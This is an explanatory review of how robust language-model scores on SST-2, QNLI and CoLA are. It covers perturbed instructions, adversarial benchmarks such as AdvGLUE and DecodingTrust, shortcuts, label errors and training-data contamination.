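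Solved examples also reduced the losses more on QNLI and CoLA than on SST-2, perhaps because SST-2's answer words already supply much of the information that examples provide. Replacing QNLI's answer words with "yes" and "no" and seeing whether the loss shrinks would test this directly. All six QNLI instructions in Agrawal and colleagues' study use the original answer words, so it is unclear from their results how much of the difficulty comes from the task and how much from those words.

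GPT-4 is an apparent exception, with a PDR of only 0.05 on QNLI. But Zhu and colleagues report in a separate table that its accuracy on QNLI with clean instructions was 64.5%, so even a fall to guessing would have given a PDR of only about 0.22. Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, found a similar problem when they asked models to identify relationships between people and organizations. Alpaca's scores varied little between instructions on one dataset, but they concluded that this was not evidence of robustness because its average F1 was only 20, which they considered about as good as random selection.

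QNLI's rank among the tasks also depends on which part of the prompt changes. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) shuffled the words of the test items rather than changing the instruction. Among the GLUE tasks, performance fell most on CoLA, while models kept most of their performance on SST-2. A task can therefore depend heavily on its instruction without being the most sensitive to changes in its sentences.

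### What the proposed explanations leave open

Agrawal and colleagues found that PDR correlates with an instruction's similarity to the original, but similarity leaves much of the variation in PDR unexplained. They measured similarity by using a language model to turn each instruction into a list of 4,096 numbers, then comparing the lists. A straight-line relationship with similarity accounts for about 30% of the variation in PDR for TextFooler and 48% for DeepWordBug (the squares of the correlations).

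Neither correlation shows that lower similarity caused the errors. A search program adds edits because they lower accuracy, and each edit also tends to make the instruction less similar to the original. The number of edits could therefore produce much of each correlation by itself. Comparing instructions with the same number of randomly chosen edits would remove this problem.

The stronger correlation for DeepWordBug is also hard to attribute to lost meaning. "Clahsify" means the same as "classify" to a human reader, so a lower similarity score partly reflects how the model that computes it handles misspellings. If Llama 3 and Flan-T5 have trouble with the same misspellings, similarity will predict their errors even when the meaning hasn't changed.

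Sun and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in correctly written instructions. They measured how far each new instruction was from the nearest familiar one in the model's internal representation. Flan-T5-11B lost only 0.5 points with new instructions for MMLU, which were closest to the familiar ones, and 3.4 points with those for BIG-bench question answering, which were farthest away. The overall relationship was weak, though, with a p-value of 0.08. Familiarity probably matters, but this distance doesn't predict well which instructions will lower accuracy.

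Zhu and colleagues tried to explain individual errors by estimating which words most affected a model's output. Their main method calculates how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in the numbers that represent each word, then rescales the results so the most influential word scores 1 and the least influential 0. They call these scores "attention," but they are different from the attention weights a language model calculates internally. A second method, which deletes each word and measures how much the error changes, gave similar results.

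With a clean SST-2 instruction, a word such as "lazy" in the film comment scored high and the model correctly answered "negative." In another case, DeepWordBug changed "Determine" to "Qetermine" in the instruction. The misspelled word then scored high, "awful" in the comment scored low, and the model answered incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues concluded that perturbations draw a model's focus away from the text it should classify.

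The examples are consistent with this idea but don't establish it. Because of the rescaling, one very influential word lowers the scores of all the others, so "awful" could have had as much effect as before and still received a lower score. Zhu and colleagues chose cases in which the model was right with the clean instruction and wrong with the perturbed one. To test the explanation, they would need to check how often the same shift occurs when the answer stays correct.

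In some cases, the added text helped. In one, when the statement "and true is true" was added, the model gave the label "not_entailment" a higher score and changed from a wrong answer to a right one. Distraction alone cannot explain this, because the same kind of irrelevant text made the model worse on other items.

Zhu and colleagues also searched for words that make an instruction more or less robust, but the results were inconclusive too. On CoLA, perturbed instructions containing "acting" or "detection" tended to lower Flan-T5-large's accuracy less than those containing "analyze" or "assess." On MRPC, the GLUE task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, the instructions that lowered accuracy and those that didn't used largely the same words. They therefore advise against judging an instruction by its individual words.

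## What happens when the test sentence is changed instead of the instruction?

Researchers can also keep the instruction the same and alter the test sentences, for instance by misspelling a word in a movie review. A change to one sentence can make the model get only that sentence wrong, while a change to the instruction can affect every answer.

Tests with altered samples address the risk that the text a model is given contains errors or is written to mislead it. Suppose a company uses a model to label a million customer comments. If 5% of the comments contain a typing error, and one in ten of those errors leads to a wrong label, the model makes 5,000 extra mistakes. If a single typing error in the instruction lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, the model makes 100,000 extra mistakes. The company can test its instruction before using it, but customers write the comments, and some of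 them may want to mislead the model.

### Building AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE, a collection of altered GLUE items that Wang and colleagues released in 2021, covers SST-2, QNLI, QQP, MNLI and RTE. It does not include CoLA, where a small edit can change the right answer. The team built the collection with 14 methods, counting StressTest and CheckList twice each because both supply irrelevant text to add as well as complete test sentences.

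| Type of change | Methods | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Words | TextBugger, TextFooler, BertAttack, SememePSO, CompAttack | Misspell or replace the words that matter most to the model |
| Sentences | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | Rephrase or restructure the sentence |
| Sentences | StressTest, CheckList | Add a pointless statement, a random web link or a user name |
| Human-written items | StressTest, CheckList, ANLI, AdvSQuAD | Test numbers, negation or the order of events, or use text that people wrote to fool a model |

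The automatic methods need a model to attack. The team used three surrogates, models that stand in for the ones the benchmark will later test: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models working together, all fine-tuned on GLUE. They then built the collection as follows:

1. They took every development item from SST-2 and RTE and a sample of 1,000 from each larger task.
2. They altered the items until a surrogate gave a wrong answer.
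3. They kept an altered item only if it also fooled the other two surrogates.
4. They discarded items in which more than 15% of the words had changed. For rephrased sentences, they kept those that a similarity score rated closest to the original.
5. They showed each remaining item to five crowdworkers, and kept it if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original one.

The finished test set has 4,978 items, including 1,420 for SST-2 and 968 for QNLI. The team skipped the human check for human-written items and items with added irrelevant text because it considered them already valid.

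The question in one QNLI item is "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?" The sentence paired with it mentions a huge influx of people but breaks off at "amounted to ca.", just before the number, and doesn't contain the answer. When the team added a random web link to the end of the question, all three surrogates answered that the sentence did contain it.

### How many altered items were invalid?

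Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that around 90% of the automatically generated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but their breakdown supports a lower figure. The team discarded between 60% and 80% of the examples before any person saw them, because they failed to fool all the surrogate models or changed too many words. Of the rest, the team removed 30% to 40% because the crowdworkers disagreed, and 20% to 30% because the workers' majority label differed from the original.

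If both percentages refer to the examples that reached the crowdworkers, the human check removed between 50% and 70% of them. The 90% is the share that failed at least one filter, including one unrelated to meaning. Removing 50% to 70% is still bad, because these examples had already passed automatic checks that were supposed to preserve the meaning.

The problem was worst on QNLI, where the filters removed 95% of the successful attacks, compared with 86% on SST-2. The team also measured agreement between crowdworkers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Filtering raised it from 0.11 to 0.44 for altered QNLI pairs and from 0.26 to 0.52 for altered SST-2 comments. A study that skips the human check will therefore count many reasonable answers as errors, especially on QNLI.

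### Why the scores are so low

Every model in the AdvGLUE paper scored far lower on the altered items than on the originals. The SST-2 and QNLI columns show accuracy on altered items, in percent.

| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | Altered SST-2 | Altered QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 39.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 52.5 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.2 | 41.7 | 58.6 | 57.5 |
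| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 63.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 | 57.9 | 57.9 |

ELECTRA-large, an encoder from 2020, had the highest average score on the unchanged sentences, 93.16, but fell to 41.69 on the changed ones. Much of the drop came from the entailment tasks MNLI and RTE, where its accuracy was below 25%. On SST-2 and QNLI it did slightly better than guessing.

The team kept the automatically altered items because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa, so these scores don't estimate how often a model would be wrong about ordinary text, or even about altered text in general. This selection also largely explains BERT's score of 33% on SST-2, which is well below guessing. The BERT in the table was trained separately from the one used to select the items, but the two evidently share many weaknesses.

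The team's filtering statistics give a better idea of how common such weaknesses are. On SST-2, the average automatic method fooled a surrogate on 63% of the comments that the surrogate had labeled correctly, but produced an item that passed every filter for only 6.5% of them. On QNLI, the figures were 64% and 3.9%. The 6.5% and 3.9% figures probably understate the danger, because the team also threw out valid changes that fooled only one surrogate, and an attacker could try several methods on the same comment. But they are far below the error rates in the table.

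This selection also favors models that make different mistakes from BERT and RoBERTa, since they will score higher on AdvGLUE even if they have just as many weaknesses. ELECTRA's low score shows that models other than the surrogates share some of these weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses a very different model would have.

A single crowdworker's answer matched the majority label for 87% of the filtered SST-2 items and 85% of the QNLI pairs. These figures are not an independent estimate of human performance, because the team had kept only items on which at least four of five workers agreed. A worker picked at random would therefore match the majority at least 80% of the time on average.

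### Sentences from other sources

Test sentences can also be taken from other datasets. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on GLUE's training data and tested them on datasets with the same kinds of label, whose items were not chosen to fool the models. The SST-2 classifiers had to label reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian online shop Flipkart. For QNLI, they converted NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, and for CoLA they collected a dataset called Grammar Test.

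| | SST-2 (accuracy) | QNLI (accuracy) | CoLA (Matthews correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 94.7 | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| T5-large | 93.8 | 81.7 | 26.3 |
| BERT-base | 89.4 | 78.3 | 17.7 |
| People | 92.4 | 81.1 | 59.0 |

ELECTRA-large labeled 94.7% of the reviews from other websites correctly, compared with 58.6% of AdvGLUE's altered film comments. Switching from film criticism to shopping reviews lowered accuracy far less than small changes that a program had selected because they caused errors.

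Models and people both did worse on the news questions than they usually do on QNLI, so some of these pairs are probably harder or have unreliable labels. On CoLA, people did much better than every model. Using new sentences also avoids the problem that kept CoLA out of AdvGLUE, because each sentence comes with its own label. But the labels in Grammar Test may follow a different standard of acceptability from CoLA's. The human annotators, who had seen only a few examples from the original dataset, scored just 59.0.

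For these fine-tuned models, the source of the training examples was known. With instruction-tuned models, it is hard to know which sources are new.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on altered samples

In February 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and nine other models on AdvGLUE's public development set (*On the Robustness of ChatGPT*). ChatGPT had the lowest error rate on all five tasks, but it was still wrong on 39.9% of the 148 altered SST-2 comments and 34.5% of the 148 QNLI pairs.

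With so few items, the margin of error is about eight points. On SST-2, ChatGPT classified only one more item correctly than Flan-T5. Two older models, GPT-J and BLOOM, had the same error rates on all five tasks, although BLOOM has about 30 times as many parameters. This is probably because each model gave the same answer to every item in a task, in which case the test didn't measure their robustness. The main results also omit accuracy on the unaltered items, so they don't show how many of ChatGPT's errors the alterations caused.

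Some of the errors are clear. One QNLI question, with a random user name added at the front, asks what kind of body of water supposedly hides Genghis Khan's burial site. The sentence paired with it mentions a river diverted over his grave, but ChatGPT answered that the sentence didn't contain the answer.

In another pair, the label looks wrong. The question is what minimum is required to teach in Canada, and according to the sentence, most provinces require a second bachelor's degree to become a qualified teacher. Most readers would accept this as an answer, as ChatGPT did, but the label is "not_entailment." The only change was an added user name. The AdvGLUE team exempted changes of this type from human checking, so a mistake in the original label could easily have survived.

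Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested text from a new source. They suspected that ChatGPT had trained on all of GLUE, so they chose 331 Flipkart reviews from a dataset released in 2022, though they acknowledge that ChatGPT may have trained on similar product reviews. ChatGPT had an F1 of 60.6, the same as DeBERTa-large, which has 435 million parameters. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the paper lists the task as having two labels but gives random guessing a score of only 20, which is inconsistent.

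*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad study of the trustworthiness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used AdvGLUE's much larger hidden test set. It also introduced AdvGLUE++, built by running five word-level attacks on three instruction-tuned models: Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. The table shows accuracy in percent with the simplest of three prompts.

| Samples | GPT-3.5, SST-2 | GPT-4, SST-2 | GPT-3.5, QNLI | GPT-4, QNLI |
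|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals of the AdvGLUE items | 84.2 | 87.4 | 78.3 | 87.8 |
| AdvGLUE | 62.6 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 80.2 |
| AdvGLUE++, made with Alpaca | 64.9 | 77.2 | 54.2 | 57.5 |
| AdvGLUE++, made with Vicuna | 72.9 | 84.6 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| AdvGLUE++, made with StableVicuna | 70.6 | 78.6 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

On AdvGLUE, GPT-3.5 lost 26% of its original accuracy on SST-2 and 14% on QNLI. When Zhu and colleagues perturbed the instructions for ChatGPT instead, it lost more on QNLI (25%) than on SST-2 (17%). This fits the idea that QNLI depends more on its instruction than SST-2 does. But GPT-4 lost more on SST-2 in both kinds of test.

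GPT-4's accuracy on the original QNLI pairs was also much higher than the 64.5% that Zhu and colleagues measured with clean instructions. *DecodingTrust* used "yes" and "no" as answer labels instead of "entailment" and "not_entailment," which may explain much of the difference, although the two studies used different items.

*DecodingTrust* also tested a prompt that warned the models about typing errors, replaced words and grammatical mistakes. With the warning, GPT-4's accuracy on altered SST-2 comments rose from 69.9% to 75.1%, but GPT-3.5's fell from 62.6% to 58.7%. A longer description of the task reduced GPT-4's accuracy on altered QNLI pairs from 80.2% to 71.3%. The paper concludes that the choice of prompt had no significant influence on robustness, but a nine-point drop on 968 pairs is far too large to be due to chance. The longer description also reduced GPT-4's accuracy on the original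 pairs by six points, so most of the drop seems to be ordinary sensitivity to the instruction.

Some answers were wrong because they weren't among the permitted labels. GPT-4 often labeled a comment "neutral," while GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that a sentence was jumbled or unclear. With the warning, such replies made up 9.8% of GPT-3.5's answers to altered items across all tasks, compared with 2.6% of its answers to the originals.

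### Items made for newer models

*DecodingTrust* introduced AdvGLUE++ to test whether attacks developed against models more similar to GPT-4 would lower accuracy more. On average they did, with GPT-4 scoring 78.2% on AdvGLUE and 55.6% on the AdvGLUE++ items made with Alpaca. But on SST-2, GPT-4 scored higher on all three AdvGLUE++ sets than on AdvGLUE.

The largest drop was on QQP, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 92.2% on AdvGLUE to 23.1% on the Alpaca items, far below what guessing would score. Invalid labels plausibly explain part of the drop, because replacing one word can easily change whether two questions mean the same thing. The account of how AdvGLUE++ was made mentions no human check like AdvGLUE's, so the low scores on QQP and QNLI are weaker evidence of fragility than they seem.

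Xu, Kong and colleagues argue in *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (2024) that items made to fool one model can't properly measure the robustness of another. They had the model under test alter the samples itself. On SST-2, the altered samples fooled GPT-3.5 in 75.2% of cases, compared with 33.0% for the earlier benchmark items. In one case, GPT-3.5 called a comment positive after ":)" was added, although the reviewer was excited only about leaving the theater.

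The 75.2% measures whether an attack can succeed, and the method could choose the most successful of several altered versions. If nine independent attempts each had only a 15% chance of fooling a model, at least one would still succeed on 77% of comments. Xu and colleagues used an automatic filter to limit the number of changed words and preserve the meaning, but many of the examples that crowdworkers rejected for AdvGLUE had passed a similar filter.

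Both collections are still in use. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ to test compressed language models on SST-2, QQP and MNLI. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety and security of language models, includes AdvGLUE++ and 576 items from AdvGLUE, the same number of public development items that Wang, Hu and colleagues used. The labels for the development items have been public since 2021, so recent models may have trained on them.

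### Changing one feature of a sentence at a time

As with instructions, tests that don't search for changes that cause errors generally find smaller losses in accuracy. *DecodingTrust* rewrote all 872 SST-2 development sentences in several styles. Misspellings and extra spaces, which were not chosen for their effect on the models, reduced GPT-4's accuracy only from 94.4% to 93.8% and GPT-3.5's from 88.7% to 87.4%. The most heavily altered Biblical versions reduced GPT-4's accuracy to 83.1% and GPT-3.5's to 63.1%.

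Part of the larger drop probably comes from flaws in the rewritten sentences. *aiXamine* includes a comment that praises a film as a "refreshingly serious look at young women." One version in the style of Romantic poetry breaks off after "the film's young ladies' view," which leaves out the praise. If a model can't tell whether this version is positive, the reason may be the missing praise rather than the poetic style.

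In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) designed a more controlled test. They had GPT-4o make one small change at a time to randomly chosen samples, using 17 types of change that ranged from spelling to dialect. Crowdworkers checked that each change was correct and fluent, then labeled the new sentence without seeing the original label. The researchers updated the label if the right answer had changed and discarded sentences that had become neutral. This left up to about 100 altered sentences of each type for SST-2, the only one of the three GLUE tasks that the study included.

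They measure the percentage of items on which a model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They count improvements too, because a model that gets an item right only after rewording also depends on the wording. The table shows this percentage for some of the changes to SST-2 comments.

| Change | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 22.9 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
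| Added word or phrase expressing an opinion | 19.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Active to passive | 9.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Singaporean English | 9.8 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Spelling | 4.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 17 types | 6.5 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Spelling mistakes had no effect on three of the four large models in the table. Negation made all four perform worse, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o. Each of these figures comes from only about 100 comments, so small differences between models mean little. The 95% range for GPT-5 on negation, for example, is 10.5% to 25.4%.

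The negation test also differs from AdvGLUE, where the label never changes, in that about half of the negated comments had a new right answer. A model that ignored small edits would do well on AdvGLUE and badly on the negation test.

Nobody selected the comments for causing errors, so these percentages show the effect of each change on a typical film comment better than AdvGLUE's scores do. Their average still isn't an overall error rate for ordinary use, because it weights all 17 types equally, regardless of how common they are in real comments.

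GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran with a setting that lets answers vary between runs, so some answers could have changed by chance. But neither model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on any of the 100 comments with spelling changes, which suggests that this variation was small. When Otmakhova and colleagues told GPT-5 in advance that the text contained an added negation, its result on the negated SST-2 comments stayed the same.

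## What can a high score hide even when nothing is perturbed?

A model can score well on unaltered test items without much of the skill the task is meant to measure. It may rely on a surface cue that usually goes with the right label, have learned to reproduce mistakes in the labels, or have been trained on the task or the test items themselves. These possibilities also affect perturbation tests, because those tests measure how far the score drops from its level on unaltered items.

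### How a shortcut earns accuracy

A shortcut is a surface cue that lets a model predict a dataset's labels without the skill the task is meant to test. Training and test items usually come from the same source, so a cue that a model learns from the training set tends to work on the test set too.

Suppose that 95 of 100 film comments contain an obvious word of praise or criticism that matches the label, and the other five reverse such a word with "not" or "hardly." A model that classifies comments by that word alone scores 95%. A second model classifies the reversals correctly but gets five other comments wrong, so it also scores 95%. On a new set where half the comments contain a reversal, the first model falls to 50% and the second stays near 95%.

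Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone, which isn't enough to do the task properly. The classifier still chose the right one of three labels for about 67% of the pairs in SNLI, an older inference dataset, and 53% in MNLI, compared with about 33% for guessing. Crowdworkers had written the second sentences to fit a given label, and their writing habits made the label predictable. For example, they often used words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction.

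Wang and colleagues checked whether the labels in GLUE's diagnostic set could be predicted from the second sentence of each pair alone. They trained one classifier on the second sentences of SNLI and another on those of MNLI, which labeled only 32.7% and 36.4% of the diagnostic examples correctly. These low scores make sense because the set's creators often edited one sentence to make several nearly identical pairs with different labels. However, the check covered only the diagnostic set, and a classifier that reads one sentence can't detect a cue that depends on both.

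In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for such cues with a set of inference examples called HANS. A model might assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made up only of its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor," but doesn't entail it. McCoy and colleagues used templates to produce 30,000 pairs with this kind of overlap, half with entailment and half without. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, did well on MNLI's own test items, but on HANS it was right about nearly all the pairs with entailment and wrong about most of the others.

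These results show how shortcuts work, but they come from other datasets. QNLI is less likely to have the flaw that Gururangan and colleagues found, because its sentences come from Wikipedia and the crowdworkers who wrote its questions weren't writing to fit a label. Word overlap is a more plausible shortcut in QNLI, though GLUE's makers selected the pairs to make it less predictive.

The source material for WNLI, another GLUE task, leaves out simple statistical cues by design. In 2019, BERT scored 65.1 on WNLI, the same as always giving the more common label, while people scored 95.9. The lack of cues may explain part of that gap, but WNLI also has only 634 training pairs. Memorizing those pairs can lower a model's score on the development set, where some of the training sentences appear with the opposite label. The largest version of T5 later scored 94.5, so models could eventually do the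 task without the usual cues.

### Shortcuts in the three tasks

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could treat the first release of QNLI as an easier task than the one described in their paper, and write that the second release prevents this. They don't say what the easier task was, but it may have involved ranking sentences.

GLUE requires a separate decision on each pair of a question and a sentence. If developers know that exactly one of two sentences answers a question, their system only has to choose the better one. Suppose a model gives the correct sentence a 90% chance of containing the answer and the wrong one 70%. It accepts both if it classifies the pairs separately, making one mistake, but if it compares them, it accepts only the correct sentence and gets both pairs right.

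In their 2019 paper, RoBERTa's developers reported that recent leaderboard systems had treated QNLI as a ranking task, which made it much simpler. They did the same for their own leaderboard entry, but also reported a development-set score without ranking to allow comparison with BERT. A QNLI score from that period may therefore reflect a model's ability to pick the best candidate, which is easier than deciding whether a single sentence contains an answer.

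Some systems scored higher on the second release of QNLI than on the first. Nangia and Bowman report gains of 1.6 points for BERT-large and 0.5 points for the smaller BERT-base. BigBird's 4.6-point lead over people on QNLI compares results from two different test sets, because Nangia and Bowman collected their human answers on the first release and BigBird was scored on the second.

Opinion words are the obvious cue in SST-2. The 2018 classifier that ignored word order shows that a model can use them to come close to a high score, but a model that relies on them will often miss negation.

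Newer models handle negation better, but not perfectly. In tests by Otmakhova and colleagues, negation still changed whether GPT-5's answer was right for about a sixth of the comments. An overall score can hide a weakness of this size. If one comment in ten depended on a negation and a model got a sixth of those wrong, its accuracy would fall by less than two percentage points.

CoLA's single score combines different kinds of grammatical fault. A model could reject "Maryann should leaving" just because "should leaving" is an unusual pair of words. To reject "What did Bill buy potatoes and?", it has to connect "what" at the start with the gap at the end. In a 2019 study, Warstadt and Bowman sorted CoLA's development sentences by grammatical features and compared models' results on each group. BERT and OpenAI's first GPT model, whose overall scores were already near the human estimate, did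 well on passive sentences and sentences with two objects, such as "Sue gave Dan a book," but had more trouble with questions and other sentences that link distant words.

It is less clear whether current models still have these weaknesses in CoLA and QNLI. The study by Otmakhova and colleagues covers neither task, and a model that has trouble with negation in film reviews won't necessarily have trouble with long questions.

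### Wrong and disputed labels

If a label is wrong, a model loses credit for the right answer and gains credit for the wrong one. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average error rate of 3.3% across ten commonly used datasets, but that average doesn't show the rate for CoLA, QNLI or SST-2. Nangia and Bowman collected answers from crowdworkers that offer a rough substitute. They compared the majority answer with the official label, first for all the sampled items and then only for those on which all five workers agreed.

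| | CoLA | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, all sampled items | 66.4 | 97.8 | 91.2 |
| Crowdworkers, unanimous items | 83.6 | 100.0 | 95.1 |
| BERT, all test items | 60.5 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| BERT, unanimous items | 69.2 | 97.5 | 93.6 |

SST-2's labels look reliable. Whenever all five workers agreed about a comment, the label matched their answer, so the 2.2% disagreement came entirely from comments on which the workers were split. A few labels outside the sample of 500 could still be wrong.

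When all five workers agreed on a QNLI item, their answer contradicted the label 4.9% of the time. They may all have misunderstood the task, but the conversion of SQuAD into QNLI could also have produced wrong labels. SQuAD's workers highlighted an answer in only one place, so if another sentence in the paragraph also answered the question, the conversion would label that sentence as not containing the answer. A model that correctly said it did would be marked wrong.

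The CoLA scores are Matthews correlations, so they do not translate directly into error rates. If 70% of the unanimous sentences were acceptable and disagreements were equally common for both labels, a correlation of 0.836 would mean that the workers contradicted about 7% of the labels. The linguistics students' majority vote contradicted 13% in a different sample, which included sentences the students disagreed on. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes by the workers or students rather than errors in the labels.

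Wrong labels limit how high a meaningful score can be. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a two-label task are wrong. A model that always gives the truly correct answer scores 95%. If a model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the labels, its expected score is:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

The second product is the credit the model gets when its wrong answer happens to match a wrong label. To score above 95%, a model would have to give wrong answers to many of the mislabeled items. It could learn to do this if the training labels contained the same kinds of mistakes.

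The largest T5 model, fine-tuned on QNLI, scored 96.9%, higher than the 95.1% that people scored even on the unanimous items. Either the workers were wrong on many of the 4.9% of items where they disagreed with the labels, or T5 had learned from its roughly 105,000 training pairs some of the patterns that the conversion introduced. A rise from 95% to 97% on QNLI is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at recognizing answers.

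Random label mistakes also make losses from perturbation look slightly smaller. If a model's true accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, its PDR is 0.22. If 5% of the labels were wrong, measured accuracy would fall from 86% to 68%, a PDR of 0.21. If 13% were wrong, it would fall from about 80% to 65%, a PDR of 0.19. These mistakes are therefore a minor problem for measuring robustness but a larger one for comparing models that all score above 90%.

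### Practice on the task

Before it is tested on a benchmark, a model may have been trained on other examples of the same task, on the test items without their labels, or on the test items with their labels. Training on other examples was a normal part of GLUE in 2018, but it causes confusion when readers assume that an instruction-tuned model performed the task from the instruction alone.

Google trained Flan-T5 on the Flan 2022 collection of 1,836 tasks. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Flan Collection* that it combines several earlier collections, including Flan 2021. Flan 2021 has 62 datasets, including SST-2 and QNLI, with ten instructions written for each. Yan and colleagues, who drew on the same datasets, also list CoLA among their model's training tasks. Flan-T5 had therefore been trained on all three tasks, under several different instructions, before anyone tested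 it on perturbed instructions.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), who made Flan 2021, also tested what happens without this practice. They trained several versions of FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, and tested each version only on types of task left out of its instruction tuning. For SST-2, they left out all the sentiment tasks. For QNLI, they left out all the inference tasks and also the paraphrase tasks, which they considered too similar. The table compares their results with those of models that had been trained on such tasks.

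| Model | Practice before the test | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, 137 billion parameters | None on tasks of this type | 92.6 | 59.6 |
| Flan-T5-large, about 0.8 billion | The task, mixed with many others | 94.8 | 85.1 |
| T5, 11 billion | Fine-tuning on the task | 97.5 | 96.9 |

The figures for Flan-T5-large come from Zhu and colleagues, and the others from Wei and colleagues. Training on the task made little difference on SST-2. On QNLI, FLAN barely did better than guessing, and adding 12 solved examples to the prompt raised its average only to 62.0%. A model less than a hundredth of its size scored 25 points higher after training on the task.

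The models had different pre-training, and the researchers used different instructions and test items, so this is not a controlled comparison. But training on the task is the most likely explanation for such a large gap. Flan-T5's clean accuracy on QNLI is therefore poor evidence that it can perform an unfamiliar task from its instruction.

Practice could also partly explain why Flan-T5 lost less accuracy than Llama 3 in the study by Agrawal and colleagues, since a model that recognizes the task may not need most of the instruction. Flan 2021's prompts for classification tasks listed the permitted answers, so Flan-T5 had practice in replying with one of them. This would make it less likely to lose credit for an answer in the wrong form.

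But training on a task does not always make a model's results stable. Flan-T5-large lost a third of its QNLI accuracy when Zhu and colleagues perturbed its instructions. Even with clean instructions, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, slightly more than the 4.9 points for FLAN, which was not trained on inference tasks.

Flan-T5 also did fairly well on tasks it had not been trained on. Longpre and colleagues list MMLU among the benchmarks they kept out of the Flan 2022 collection, and Sun and colleagues found that the largest Flan-T5 model they tested scored only half a point lower on it with new instructions. General training in following instructions may therefore partly explain the model's stability, along with training on GLUE.

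### Test items in the training data

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes a search for GLUE's test items in C4, the collection of web pages Google used to pre-train T5. The search ignored capitalization and punctuation but otherwise required an exact match.

| Part of the test item | Share found in C4 |
|---|---|
| CoLA sentence | 14.4% |
| SST-2 comment | 11.0% |
| QNLI sentence | 53.6% |
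| QNLI question | 1.8% |

The high figure for QNLI sentences is unsurprising, since they come from Wikipedia and many websites copy its text. Each QNLI item pairs a sentence with a question, and C4 can contain both parts of at most 1.8% of the items. Few of the questions appear elsewhere on the web because crowdworkers wrote them for SQuAD.

The search found no posted copy of a dataset that had put test labels into C4. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), exposure to an item together with its label is usually more serious than exposure to the item alone, because the model can memorize the answer.

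CoLA may be a partial exception, because linguists mark unacceptable sentences with an asterisk. A web page that quotes one of CoLA's sentences may therefore include its label, even if it never mentions CoLA. A search that ignores punctuation would find the sentence but miss the asterisk. For SST-2, the rest of the page a comment appears on might show whether the reviewer liked the film.

A model's score doesn't necessarily rise when its pre-training text contains test items without their labels. Wei and colleagues compared FLAN's accuracy on all the items in a dataset with that on the "clean" ones, which shared no long run of words with its pre-training text. On RTE, another GLUE task, FLAN scored 84.1% on all 277 items and 84.2% on the 183 clean ones. On SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset behind QNLI, almost every item overlapped with the pre-training text. But in 97.2% of the overlapping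 items, only the paragraph overlapped, and just five items had both the question and the answer in the pre-training text.

The clean subset is an imperfect comparison because its items may be easier or harder than the rest for unrelated reasons. It can also be very small. Only 106 of the 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 items were clean, so the score on them has a wide margin of error.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four large text collections for the test sets of 82 datasets. It did not find 67 of them, but it did find the test set for RTE, another GLUE task. The search included only datasets with at least two pieces of input text, such as a question and a sentence, so it excluded CoLA and SST-2.

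*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) gathers evidence of this kind from many researchers. Contributors reported GLUE development or test data in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as well as in C4 and three other text collections. But the paper lists GLUE as a whole and includes any reported contamination above 0%, so the listing is not evidence that GPT-4 had been exposed to items from CoLA, QNLI or SST-2 in particular.

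### How detection works and where it fails

The most direct method is to search the training text. Researchers have looked for whole items, runs of 50 characters and runs of 13 words. Many GLUE items are too short for the 13-word method. CoLA's "They can sing" has three words, so it could appear in the training data without producing a match. The search also requires access to the training text, which developers of commercial models rarely publish.

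Searches for exact text also miss altered copies of test items. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), experiments have found that training on masked or otherwise changed test items can raise scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same source. A model trained on a paraphrased SST-2 comment and its label could therefore score higher even if a search for the original comment found nothing.

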